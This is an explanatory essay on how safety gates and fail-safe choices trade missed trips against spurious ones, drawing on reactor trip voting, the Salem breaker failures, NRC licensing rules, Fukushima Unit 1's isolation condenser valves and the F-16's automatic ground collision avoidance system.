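With two channels, a designer can reduce spurious trips only by accepting more missed ones, or the reverse, but a third channel makes it possible to reduce both. Tripping on two of four channels instead of two of three doubles the spurious trips but cuts the missed ones by a factor of about 75, which is worthwhile when a missed trip could damage the core.

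Voting also makes it practical to have many gates. By the stacking formula from the previous section, fifteen conditions with one channel each would produce a spurious shutdown 14% of the time. If each condition has four channels and needs two votes, the figure is about 0.9%.

The fourth channel is also useful during maintenance. Technicians normally test a pressure channel by putting it in the tripped state, so that any one of the other three can shut the reactor down. On the same assumptions, the chance of a spurious trip rises to about 3% during the test, but a missed trip becomes slightly less likely. Technicians can't test the older startup channels this way, because those trip on one of two and the test would shut the reactor down. They have to bypass the channel under test and rely on the other. For the newer AP1000 reactor, the NRC lists a two-of-four vote for the source range channels,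 which monitor the core at the lowest power levels. The trip also has a brief delay after the detectors switch on, to avoid a false alarm.

A vote is a weighted sum in which each channel that trips counts as 1 and the threshold is 2. Averaging the pressure readings instead would be less reliable. If three sensors correctly read 2,400 psi and the fourth is stuck at a normal 2,235, the average is about 2,359, below the setpoint, so the reactor keeps running. Under the vote, the three working channels trip and the reactor shuts down.

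### Salem, 1983

All of these figures assume that the failures are independent. At Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey, they weren't.

On 22 February 1983, the reactor was starting up and had reached 20% power when the water in a steam generator ran low. The protection system sent a valid trip signal, but neither breaker opened. Operators had been watching the level fall and shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later. According to the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, the investigation focused on why the operators had shut it down and didn't reveal that both breakers had failed.

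The plant restarted, and on 25 February, at 12% power, both breakers failed again on the same kind of signal. This time the operators took longer, shutting the reactor down manually after 25 seconds, according to the NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1983). Their quick response on 22 February had protected the reactor but also hidden the first failure, which people recognized only because of the second, according to the NRC.

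NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to excessive wear, caused by improper maintenance, in the devices that release the breakers when the current stops. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* reports that the breakers had already failed periodically, most recently on 9 January, and that workers had then applied an unapproved lubricant, which may have made the breakers stick.

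If two breakers each fail 1% of the time, independently, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. Salem's breakers shared a design and a maintenance program, so whatever damaged one was likely to damage the other. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose that 5% of each channel's failures in the four-channel example come from a cause that disables every channel at once. The chance of a missed trip is then at least 5% of 1%, or 0.05%, which is more than 100 times the 0.0004% in the table, and adding more channels of the same kind barely reduces it.

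The remedy is a second way of doing the job that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Salem already had one. The manual switch also energized a separate coil that forced the breakers open, whereas the automatic signal relied solely on the worn devices. The NRC later required Westinghouse plants to connect the automatic signal to the second coil as well. This was part of a wider set of changes to trip reliability and plant management, which the agency announced to all operating reactors in NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983). (ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram", a disturbance that should shut the reactor down but doesn't.)

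The same principle can be applied to measurements. The NRC expects most accidents to disturb several quantities at once, so that if the pressure trip fails, another trip will usually respond before the consequences become intolerable. But both Salem failures occurred in the breakers, which every automatic trip uses, so a greater variety of sensors could not have helped.

According to the NRC's manual, failure of the protection system contributes only 6.3% of the calculated risk of core damage at the Surry plant and 1.3% at Sequoyah. But if the system never worked, the total risk would be 1,300 times as high at Surry and 450 times as high at Sequoyah. The contribution is small because the calculation treats the system as extremely reliable. An error in the reliability estimate, such as an overlooked common cause of failure, would therefore have a very large effect on the total.

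### What a spurious shutdown costs

If electricity sells for $40 per megawatt-hour, an unnecessary shutdown of a 1,000-megawatt reactor costs its operator $960,000 in lost sales per day, not counting repairs or replacement power.

A spurious shutdown also adds a small safety risk without any benefit. The fuel goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so every shutdown depends on the cooling systems working. Each shutdown also subjects the plant to sudden changes in temperature and pressure.

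A typical US reactor had several unplanned shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, but the average has been below one since the early 2000s. The NRC tracks the number at each plant per 7,000 hours of operation, a little under a year, and inspects a plant more closely if the number exceeds three. The count includes justified shutdowns, so it doesn't show how much of the decline came from fewer false alarms and how much from fewer real disturbances.

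### Limiting conditions for operation

The protection system responds to the reactor's behavior, while the technical specifications attached to each plant's license also cover the condition of its safety equipment. Under 10 CFR 50.36, a "limiting condition for operation" is the lowest level of equipment performance at which the plant can operate safely. If the condition isn't met, the licensee must shut down the reactor or follow a remedy the specifications allow until it is.

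An item needs a limiting condition if it meets any one of four criteria:

- It is an instrument that detects significant deterioration in the boundary that contains the reactor's cooling water.
- It is a variable, design feature or restriction that the plant's accident analysis takes as a starting point.
- It is equipment that the plant mainly relies on to limit the consequences of an accident.
- Operating experience or a risk calculation has shown that it matters significantly to public health and safety.

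Under the rule's fourth criterion, a risk calculation can add a gate, but a low calculated risk doesn't remove an item that meets one of the other three criteria.

Safety systems usually have at least two of each component, and the NRC explains that most limiting conditions require all of them to work, so that the plant could lose any one during an accident and still cope. If one of two emergency cooling pumps breaks, the plant no longer meets its limiting condition, even though the other pump could provide enough cooling.

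When a cooling pump fails, the specifications give the plant a fixed "completion time" to repair it, typically 72 hours. If the repair takes longer, the plant must shut down. An immediate shutdown would be a poor response because it would rely on the cooling systems just when one of them is weakened. A delayed gate like this suits a failure that raises the risk of a future accident without causing immediate danger.

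Another part of the rule suggests that stopping isn't always safe. If a plant that reprocesses used fuel exceeds a safety limit, its operator must take the specified corrective action or shut down the affected process, "unless this action would further reduce the margin of safety." The corresponding paragraph for reactors has no such exception.

### Official relief from a limit

Until the 1980s, NRC regulations didn't permit plants to depart from the specifications under any circumstances. The NRC acknowledged in 1982 that complying could prevent operators from taking an action needed to protect the public. It addressed this with 10 CFR 50.54(x), which lets a plant depart from its license in an emergency if the action is immediately necessary for public health and safety and no adequate action within the rules is apparent.

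Operators don't have to wait for the NRC's permission to depart from a license condition or technical specification, because it might arrive too late. The NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* specifies that the person who takes responsibility for approving the departure must be at least a licensed senior operator.

Other cases aren't emergencies. Suppose a repair needs 80 hours but the specifications allow 72. Shutting down for the last eight hours could disturb the plant more than leaving it running. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* covers such cases, where an unexpected and temporary violation would force a shutdown or power reduction with no corresponding benefit to health and safety. The NRC can then agree not to enforce the requirement for a limited time.

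This kind of notice is an override with safeguards. The plant's operator has to request it, and the NRC, which loses no money while the reactor is off, decides. Earlier NRC guidance told staff to issue the notices infrequently and only when clearly satisfied, and stressed that they did not have to issue one even if refusal meant a shutdown. An operator that had failed to request a license amendment when there was time to do so was not supposed to benefit.

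### Letting calculated risk set the time

A fixed completion time, such as 72 hours to repair a broken pump, is the same whether everything else in the plant works or several other components are also out of service. Since the 2000s, the NRC has allowed some plants to use what it calls a risk-informed completion time, which is calculated from the total risk.

The plant maintains a computer model that estimates the yearly probability of core damage for any combination of working and broken equipment. While equipment is out of service, the plant may accumulate additional risk of up to 1 in 100,000. If R₀ is the normal yearly probability and R is the probability with the equipment broken, the permitted time in years is:

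```
time = 0.00001 / (R − R₀)
```

Suppose a broken pump raises the yearly probability from 0.00002 to 0.0002. The plant has 0.00001/0.00018 of a year, or about 20 days, to repair it. After ten days, a generator also fails, and the yearly probability rises to 0.0008. The plant has already used about half of its allowance and now uses the rest more than four times as fast, so it has a little over two days left. Two separate, fixed 72-hour limits would not have reflected this interaction.

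The total risk is compensatory, because reliable equipment in one part of the plant can allow more time for a repair in another. Several gates limit this. The extended time can't exceed 30 days, however small the calculated risk. A plant may not deliberately enter a state in which the yearly probability of core damage exceeds 1 in 1,000. It also can't use the calculation to keep running if a safety function has failed completely, such as when both emergency pumps are broken.

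These gates also protect against errors in the model. If the formula gives a plant ten months to fix a component, the analysts may have overlooked something, and the 30-day cap limits the consequences. At Salem, for example, a model that treated the two breakers as independent would have greatly underestimated the probability of both failing.

The NRC uses a similar combination of gates and calculated risk to judge permanent changes to a license. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, lists five principles. A change should comply with the regulations unless the plant also requests an exemption. It should preserve defense in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection, and leave sufficient safety margins. Any increase in risk should be small, and the plant should monitor the effects afterward.

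The fourth principle has numerical guidelines. The NRC regards an increase in the yearly probability of core damage as very small if it is less than 1 in a million. It may accept an increase of up to 1 in 100,000 if the plant's total probability is below 1 in 10,000, and it would not normally consider a larger one. Stricter guidelines apply to accidents that would release a large amount of radioactivity early. A plant can combine several changes so that some reduce risk enough to offset increases from others. But a low total risk can't make up for the loss of a layer of protection, because defense in depth is a separate requirement.

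The principles are less mechanical than a pressure trip. "Sufficient" margins and a "small" increase leave room for judgment, and reviewers can disagree about whether a change preserves defense in depth. The principles resemble gates whose setpoints a person decides case by case.

### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations completely, and the revisions so far give calculated risk a larger role. On 25 March 2026, the agency approved Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for new reactors. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that risk calculations are largely a supplement under the older rules, but are central under Part 53 to deciding which equipment counts as safety-related. Part 53 still requires technical specifications with limiting conditions for operation (eCFR), so the calculations help determine what needs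 a gating rule but don't replace the rule.

The NRC followed with a much broader proposal in July 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. It would let plants use numerical risk results to show that a modification increases risk no more than minimally, and would let them propose risk-based criteria in place of some prescriptive requirements. The NRC's list of major provisions includes no change to 50.36 or 50.54(x). Public comments closed on 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

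The NRC estimates that the proposal would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion, and Nieh presents it as removing "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism." There is a reasonable case for this, since a prescriptive rule written for one type of reactor can impose costs on another without making it safer. But risk-based criteria are harder to check. An inspector can check in minutes whether a pump works, but judging a plant's risk model takes an experienced specialist. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell telling a congressional hearing in May that the agency had been losing its "very senior, most experienced folks."

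## Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1: cooling valves that closed when power was lost

Like an American reactor's trip system, a circuit in Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan responded to a loss of power as it would to a dangerous reading, in this case by closing the valves of an emergency cooling system. When a tsunami flooded the plant's electrical panels on 11 March 2011, valves closed in the only system that could still have cooled the reactor. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted. INPO, the American nuclear industry's safety organization, estimates that the accident displaced more than 140,000 people (INPO, 2012).

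### Four valves in a row

Unit 1 entered service in March 1971 at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) first nuclear station, according to *Occurrence and Development of the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations*, which the International Atomic Energy Agency hosts. Its isolation condenser needed no pumps to remove heat after a shutdown. Steam from the reactor rose into pipes that ran through a tank of water, condensed, and flowed back. The water in the tank slowly boiled away, and the steam escaped through vents in the wall.

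The reactor had two such systems, A and B, each with about 100 cubic meters of usable water. According to TEPCO's emergency procedure, the water would last about six hours without refilling, though some staff told investigators it would last eight to ten.

The pipes carried reactor steam outside the containment, the sealed vessel around the reactor. A break there would have drained the reactor and released radioactive steam. Each system therefore had four valves, with one inside the containment and one outside on both the supply pipe and the return pipe. Closing any one of the four stopped the cooling.

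That arrangement favors stopping a leak over keeping the reactor cool. Suppose each valve independently has a 1% chance of failing to close when it should and a 1% chance of closing when it shouldn't. After a break, the chance that either pipe stays open is about 0.02%. The chance of losing cooling because at least one valve closes needlessly is 3.9%.

The Japanese government's Investigation Committee explains in *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS* (2011) how the system detected a break. Sensors compared the pressure on the outer and inner sides of a pipe bend, because a break would speed up the flow and increase the difference. Direct current, backed by batteries, normally ran through the detection circuit. If the pressure ratio exceeded three, the circuit switched the current off, which triggered the signal to close the valves. A dead battery also cut the current and triggered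 the signal. This design prevented a power failure from disabling the leak protection unnoticed.

However, the valves had electric motors and needed power to close. Without it they stayed where they were, unlike control rods, which fall when the current stops. The outer valves used DC. The inner ones used alternating current (AC) from the grid or diesel generators, because AC motors better withstand the heat and pressure inside the containment. The valves' final positions therefore depended on which electrical panels failed first.

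### From the earthquake to the flood

The earthquake struck at 14:46, and the reactor shut down automatically. The earthquake also cut off the outside power supply. Losing that power triggered another automatic isolation, which closed the main steam valves and cut the reactor off from its normal means of losing heat. This did little harm, because the diesel generators started and the rising pressure switched on both condensers at 14:52.

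The condensers cooled the reactor quickly. At 15:03, operators stopped both by closing one outer valve on each (3A and 3B). TEPCO says the reactor would otherwise have cooled faster than the permitted 55°C per hour. But several operators told the commission appointed by the Diet, Japan's parliament, that the pressure was falling so fast that they wanted to check for a leak. The country's new nuclear regulator couldn't examine their testimony because the Diet's library refused to release it.

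Operators then ran system A in short bursts to control the pressure. They opened valve 3A three times between 15:17 and 15:34, for about two minutes each time, and left the other three valves open. The largest wave flooded the site about two minutes after they last closed valve 3A.

TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* attributes the successive loss of core cooling at Units 1 to 3 to the loss of DC power. The regulator has reconstructed the order of events at Unit 1 from a data recorder that stopped at 15:36:59. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014) gives the following positions for system A:

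| Valve | Location | Motor | At 15:36:59 | After all power failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | inside, supply pipe | AC | open | unknown |
| 2A | outside, supply pipe | DC | open | closed |
| 3A | outside, return pipe | DC | closed by operators | closed |
| 4A | inside, return pipe | AC | open | unknown |

No operator had closed valve 2A. The regulator concludes that flooding cut power to the detection circuit while the circuits that closed the valve still worked. Valve 2B, its counterpart on system B, closed in the same way.

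### What people believed

The control room's indicator lamps went out. The operators couldn't remember whether they had left valve 3A open or closed, and none of them thought of the automatic closure. Nobody on the shift had seen the condenser run before that day.

At 16:42, a gauge of the reactor's water level briefly started working again. It showed the level falling by 60 centimeters in 14 minutes before the reading dropped off the scale. At 17:15, engineers in the plant's emergency center calculated that the water would reach the top of the fuel in about an hour. The falling water level was inconsistent with a working condenser, but neither the emergency center nor TEPCO's headquarters recognized this.

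The operators were more suspicious. By 17:30, they had a diesel fire pump ready as another source of water. They also sent people to check the condenser's tank, but at about 17:50 the radiation at the reactor building's doors exceeded the range of their meter, and they turned back.

At 18:18, some lamps came on again, perhaps because a wet battery had dried out. They showed that valves 2A and 3A were closed. Since 2A should have been open, the operators realized that the automatic closure had probably worked, and they opened both valves. A little steam appeared above the building and soon stopped.

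Seven minutes later, they closed 3A again. Nuclear Engineering International reports TEPCO's reasons: the lack of steam suggested that the inner valves were closed, the tank might not hold enough water, and no line was ready to supply coolant. The operators also feared that uncooled steam would break the condenser's pipes and escape. The designers had made the valves close automatically because they too were concerned about a leak.

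The shift supervisor told the emergency center that the condenser was producing little steam, but he doesn't recall saying that he had shut it off. The person who took the call thought the operators were dealing with a water shortage in the tank. At 21:30, the operators opened valve 3A again and briefly heard steam. The emergency center received this report too, but nobody there asked when the valve had been closed. The site director learned only at about 23:50 that the condenser wasn't working, according to the Science Council of Japan's *Reflections and Lessons from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (Second Report)* (2017), a working group's record and not the council's official opinion.

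The director, Masao Yoshida, had treated missing information cautiously at first. At 16:45, unable to confirm that either Unit 1 or Unit 2 was receiving cooling water, he notified the authorities of a loss of emergency cooling. He withdrew the notice ten minutes later because the level gauge was working again, then reinstated it at 17:12 when the gauge failed again. But his emergency center still assumed in its planning that the condenser was running, and worried more about Unit 2.

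The plant's equipment and its managers handled missing information in opposite ways, and both were wrong. The detection circuit responded to the loss of current as if a pipe had broken, while managers in the emergency center took the lack of information to mean that the condenser was working.

The managers' mistake also delayed the alternative, which was to inject water with a fire pump. The pump was too weak to push water into the reactor at full pressure, so someone first had to open a relief valve to lower the pressure. Opening the valve required batteries supplying 120 volts, and the Investigation Committee found no evidence that anyone at the plant tried to collect them that evening.

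### Where the inner valves stopped

The positions of valves 2A and 2B are well established, but investigators disagree about the inner valves, which nobody could move once AC power was gone. The Investigation Committee thinks the inner valves received the signal to close but lost power before they had fully closed, leaving them slightly open. It says a valve takes 20 to 30 seconds to close. When TEPCO tested the valve circuits in April 2011, the results indicated that all four inner valves were partly open.

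The Diet commission rejected this explanation. It argued that DC power couldn't have failed while AC power was still available to move the valves, because AC power charges the batteries. In its view, the condenser failed in the evening because hydrogen from the overheating core had blocked the tubes.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority found a flaw in the commission's argument. Water can disable a DC panel directly, even if the charger still has plenty of AC power. The committee's sequence was therefore possible, though the regulator could not confirm that it happened. However, the records indicate that system B's inner valves probably stayed open. They lost AC power before 15:36:59, when outer valve 2B was still open, which suggests that the circuit had not yet sent the closing signal. System A still had AC power when the recorder stopped, and nobody knows whether the power lasted long enough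 to close the valves.

The water level in tank A was normally about 80% and was still 79% just before the blackout, because the water had to heat up before it could boil away. In October 2011, the gauge showed 65%. If that reading was right, some steam reached the tank after the tsunami, so the inner valves weren't fully closed. But the reading is consistent both with valves that were only slightly open and with open valves and hydrogen in the tubes. The regulator also warns that the later explosion may have disturbed the gauges.

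TEPCO's *List of issues to be investigated* includes the isolation condenser. The Nuclear Regulation Authority began a second phase of its own investigation in September 2019, as access to the reactor buildings improved.

### How much time the condenser could have bought

The emergency cooling systems in Units 2 to 6 had valves that stayed in their current position when power failed, a design called "fail-as-is." The Science Council of Japan working group argues that with such valves, Unit 1's condenser would have kept running for about eight hours after the tsunami and delayed the meltdown.

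The working group's argument leaves out valve 3A, which operators had closed at 15:34. A fail-as-is design would have kept it closed. The valve was open for only about six of the twenty minutes before the blackout. If the power had failed while it was open, the working group would probably be right. Instead, the operators would still have had to open it themselves, and they did not find its lamp working until 18:18. An analysis cited by the regulator puts the start of core damage at about 18:00. By then, hydrogen might have blocked the tubes even with every valve open.

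If a condenser had been running when the wave arrived, it would have cooled the reactor until about 21:30, based on the six-hour estimate. The operators could have extended this by refilling the tank with the fire pump, which doesn't require lowering the reactor's pressure. That would very probably have delayed core damage, but whether it prevented the damage would have depended on how people used the extra time. Operators at Unit 2 started its steam-driven cooling system at 15:39, just before they lost power. It ran for about 70 hours, but the core still melted because the staff took too long to arrange another source of cooling.

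### Choosing which way to fail

Closing a valve on a possible break is sensible if the reactor has other means of cooling. The comparison of expected harms that set the payment agent's required confidence also applies here. Let q be the probability that the pipe is broken when the detection circuit loses current, B the harm from leaving a broken pipe open, and K the harm from closing a sound one. Closing is better if q exceeds K/(B + K).

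Suppose B is 1,000. If other cooling is available, a needless closure does little harm, so K might be 1. Closing the valves is then right even if the chance of a break is only 0.1%. If nothing else can cool the core, K might also be 1,000, and closing them is right only if a break is more likely than not.

The tsunami changed K and removed the signal at the same time. The flooding that cut power to the detection circuit also disabled the other cooling systems, so the valves closed just when closing them was most harmful. A designer who considers each fault separately would miss this. Whether a valve fails open or closed matters only when something has failed, so the comparison of harms has to assume that failure and whatever else it is likely to disable.

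The flood also provided almost no evidence about q. For half an hour before the flood, the reactor's pressure had fallen whenever operators opened valve 3A and recovered when they closed it, which a large break would have prevented. The Investigation Committee later used this pressure record to conclude that the pipes had probably not broken. The detection circuit depended on a single current, so it could not use the record.

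The control logic could distinguish "break detected" from "detector not working," much as Zabolotnii's gates for AI agents have a value for "unknown." The valves would close if a break was detected. If the detector stopped working, they would stay as they were unless other cooling was available. But checking for other cooling also takes power, so this rule would be hard to carry out in a blackout. Fail-as-is valves avoid that difficulty because they stay in whatever position the operators last chose, but they could leave a broken pipe open if the power fails too.

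Having two condensers provided less protection than it seemed to. Losing power to one system's detection circuit closed only that system's four valves, but if a control circuit on either system lost power, all eight valves closed. A single electrical fault could therefore have shut down both condensers. The regulator found no sign of flooding at the panel that supplied the control circuits, so this probably didn't happen on 11 March.

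### Changes after the accident

Japan's planning before 2011 assumed that a long blackout wouldn't happen. Guidance from 1977 required only short-term cooling without AC power, for at least 30 minutes. The Science Council of Japan working group believes TEPCO couldn't keep the condenser working mainly because it hadn't prepared for a long loss of both AC and DC power.

Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012. It has enforced new requirements for commercial reactors since 8 July 2013, based on defense in depth, according to *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter*. In March 2012, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered reactor operators to prepare to cool their reactors through a prolonged loss of AC power, using portable equipment where necessary. These measures make a total blackout less likely or easier to survive, but designers still have to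 decide what position each valve should take when it loses power.

The Investigation Committee also called for drastic reform of TEPCO's training. Its interviews suggest that the problem was partly a failure to recall what staff already knew. Many people from TEPCO described the condenser in detail and stressed that it was special because only Unit 1 had one. When the committee asked whether containment isolation valves in general open or close if power is lost, they all said they thought the valves would close.

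## The F-16 system that takes control from the pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters is software that takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and gives control back. If equipment it depends on fails, it does nothing, whereas Fukushima's isolation circuit closed the valves when it lost power, as if a pipe had broken. Although Auto GCAS is designed to prevent crashes, doing so ranks last among its three requirements.

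The system is meant to prevent accidents in which a pilot who is unconscious, disoriented or distracted flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports 34 such F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

Amy Burns, a program manager at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told *Air & Space Forces Magazine* that the F-16 received six different warning systems before Auto GCAS, but the accident rate per flight hour didn't change. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and the warnings often came so early that pilots ignored them or switched the systems off. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's guide to an open-source version for other aircraft, credits warnings with saving many lives in aviation as a whole. But fighters maneuver hard near the ground far more often than other aircraft, which creates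 more opportunities for false alarms.

### From terrain map to pull-up

Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the software uses GPS and inertial navigation to locate the aircraft on the map, scans the ground ahead and reduces it to a profile of the highest points. It continually recalculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment. When that path touches the profile plus a safety buffer, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is sure to clear the ground.

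The comparison uses the recovery path because the height a recovery needs varies enormously. A rough calculation treats the pull-up as an arc of a circle. Of the 5 g, about 1 g offsets the aircraft's weight, which leaves 4 g to bend its path upward. At speed v, the arc has a radius of v²/(4g), and recovering from a dive at angle θ uses up this much height:

```
height = v² / (4g) × (1 − cos θ)
```

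| Speed | Dive angle | Height needed |
|---|---|---|
| 400 knots | 10° | 54 feet |
| 400 knots | 60° | 1,770 feet |
| 600 knots | 10° | 121 feet |
| 600 knots | 60° | 3,980 feet |

A gate set at 2,000 feet would interrupt harmless low flying and still act too late in the steepest, fastest dives. The F-22 nevertheless uses a preset altitude, with the same recovery maneuvers as the F-16.

The calculation inside the trigger is compensatory, because extra height can make up for a steeper dive. As with the reactor's temperature formula, this is sound because the inputs all bear on one question. Here, height, speed and angle all bear on whether a recovery started now would clear the ground.

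Hobbs and colleagues describe how the designers chose when the system would take control. The designers defined "time available" as the time left before a recovery would scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds and angles and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The results led to a criterion of 1.5 seconds. If an automatic recovery starts with less time available than that, an alert pilot would already have acted, so the recovery doesn't count as a nuisance.

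According to Burns, Auto GCAS starts its recovery 0.25 to 0.8 seconds before it would be too late to avoid the ground. An aircraft in a 60-degree dive at 400 knots loses about 585 feet of height per second, so the recovery begins only 150 to 470 feet above the last point at which it could succeed.

### The record since 2014

The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in September 2014. The best-known recovery came on 5 May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice called "altitude" and then "pull up," and his instructor radioed three times for him to recover. Auto GCAS took over around the instructor's third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the instructor didn't know whether the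 pilot or the software had recovered the aircraft until they watched the cockpit recording.

In this case, two kinds of warning failed and the automatic maneuver succeeded. Other saves are harder to judge, because someone has to decide that a conscious pilot wouldn't have pulled up in time. The first pilot the system was credited with saving helped with the recovery. He pulled 7 g instead of 5 and leveled out about 1,300 feet higher than the software would have alone.

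After a recovery in July 2020, the Air Force Research Laboratory counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved by Auto GCAS. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) gives the highest published count, 13 pilots in 12 F-16s. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16 and helped develop the system, repeats that count in *Auto GCAS*. In 2012, the Air Force had projected that the system would save ten people over the F-16's remaining service life.

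The number of crashes is better evidence because it doesn't depend on guessing what a pilot would have done. The FAA VAIL Project's guide states that the F-16 had no accident of this kind in more than eight years after receiving the system. At the 1992 to 2004 rate, the whole F-16 fleet would have had about 21 such accidents in eight years, though not every F-16 has Auto GCAS and flying hours have changed. The claim of no accidents also comes from people who build such systems, and it depends on how investigators classify each crash.

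Before the system entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure, according to Shapiro. If each recovery had more than about a 0.18% chance of failing, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. The 0.18% figure applies to planned tests with working equipment. In 2016, the test squadron was still fixing problems that had appeared in service, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

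Pilots at first resisted giving up control and feared nuisance alerts, but the system's first save changed many minds, according to Service to America Medals, an awards program for public servants. The F-35 fighter received the system in 2019. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in September 2026 that the US Navy will begin installing it on two of its jet models.

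### Three requirements in strict order

The designers ranked the requirements in this order: "do no harm," "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions." Hobbs and colleagues list the main conditions under each, in generalized form.

Do no harm:

- A recovery must not hurt the pilot, damage the aircraft or make it uncontrollable.
- The pilot can interrupt a recovery or start one manually.
- Monitors check the equipment that Auto GCAS relies on. No recovery may start while any of it has failed, and normal operation resumes when the fault clears.
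- No recovery may start during aerial refueling, at very low speed, or when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. The system informs the pilot if the speed is too low.

Do not interfere:

- No recovery may start during a landing.
- The pilot can turn the system off and choose the level of protection.
- The system notifies the pilot when a recovery begins and ends, and records data about it.
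- The terrain data must be accurate and detailed enough to avoid nuisance recoveries.

Prevent collisions:

- A recovery starts when the projected recovery path meets the terrain profile, including its buffers.
- It ends as soon as the aircraft is certain to clear the ground.
- It consists of a roll to wings level and a pull-up.

Several of these conditions are gates, and together they form a conjunction:

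```
recover if  the recovery path meets the terrain
       and  no supporting equipment has failed
       and  speed and wing angle are within limits
       and  the aircraft is neither refueling nor landing
       and  the pilot has not switched the system off
```

These gates control whether the system takes a protective action, like the payment agent's freeze on transfers to a hijacked account, so each extra condition makes a rescue less likely. Wrongly blocking a recovery allows a preventable crash, while wrongly permitting one causes an unnecessary recovery, which pilots call a nuisance fly-up.

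Because of the ranking, even a certain crash can't outweigh a condition higher on the list. For example, an F-16 attached to a tanker stays under its pilot's control whatever the terrain calculation shows, because a sudden 5 g pull could bring down both aircraft.

A hard pull near the ground always carries some risk, so "do no harm," taken literally, would rule out every recovery. The engineers instead decided how much harm and interference was acceptable and chose the setpoints accordingly. The 1.5-second criterion is one such compromise. Another is the buffer around the terrain, which pilots can adjust. The "norm" mode has enough buffer for most flying, while the "min" mode shrinks it to avoid nuisance recoveries on very low flights but gives somewhat less protection.

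### Why preventing the crash comes last

A recovery based on bad data can cause the crash it is supposed to prevent. If the inertial navigation system misreported which way up the aircraft was, Auto GCAS could roll it upside down and pull it into the ground. On the Boeing 737 MAX, false sensor readings later triggered automatic nose-down commands that led to fatal crashes.

The ban on interference ranks above preventing collisions because the pilot can switch the system off. In a study of pilots' trust in Auto GCAS, one pilot indicated that a single false fly-up would probably cause pilots to switch it off. Suppose a cautious version prevents 95% of crashes and every pilot leaves it on, while a more sensitive version prevents 99% when it is on but leads one pilot in ten to disable it. The sensitive version then prevents only about 89% of crashes overall.

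Nuisance recoveries could also easily outnumber real ones. The system saved twelve aircraft in about nine years, with roughly 600 equipped, which is about one save per aircraft every 450 years. If each aircraft had one nuisance recovery a year, pilots would experience about 450 of them for every save.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that an elevator door needs the opposite balance. It must almost never fail to detect a person in the doorway, but false alarms matter less because people can usually take the stairs.

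The ranking has a drawback, which is most serious when an equipment failure itself endangers the pilot. On 6 January 2026, Taiwan lost an F-16V during a night mission. According to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*, the pilot had reported a malfunction in his mission computer that kept him from seeing his flight path or altitude. His aircraft didn't have Auto GCAS, which is difficult to install on older F-16s with analog flight controls. Taiwan urged the United States to speed up the installation.

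Auto GCAS might not have helped. A former F-16 instructor cited in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) said it uses data from the same mission computer, so it couldn't have acted if that computer had failed. This is one expert's opinion, published three days after the loss. If he is right, a single fault would have both created the danger and disabled the safeguard, as the flood did at Fukushima.

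Taiwan still has good reason to want the system. NOWnews also describes a December 2025 flight in which another Taiwanese pilot passed out and his aircraft fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before he woke up. Nothing in that account suggests an equipment failure that would have prevented an automatic recovery.

The ban on recoveries during landings leaves another gap in protection. In December 2014, an F-16 pilot died after losing his bearings while approaching a base in the Middle East. The ban could keep Auto GCAS from preventing a crash like this, depending on how the software defines the start of a landing. A pilot whom Auto GCAS had saved thought it might have prevented this crash.

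Letting the pilot interrupt a recovery carries a similar risk. A disoriented pilot may be convinced that the aircraft is climbing when it is diving and cancel a maneuver that would have saved him. The designers accepted this risk so that the pilot could stop a mistaken recovery.

### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor checks a complex controller's commands and replaces them when they become unsafe. The controller can be a human pilot or a neural network. Neither can be tested in every situation, so engineers instead verify the monitor, the backup maneuver and the switch from the controller to the backup. If the backup can always keep the aircraft safe from the point where it takes over, the aircraft stays safe whatever the controller does.

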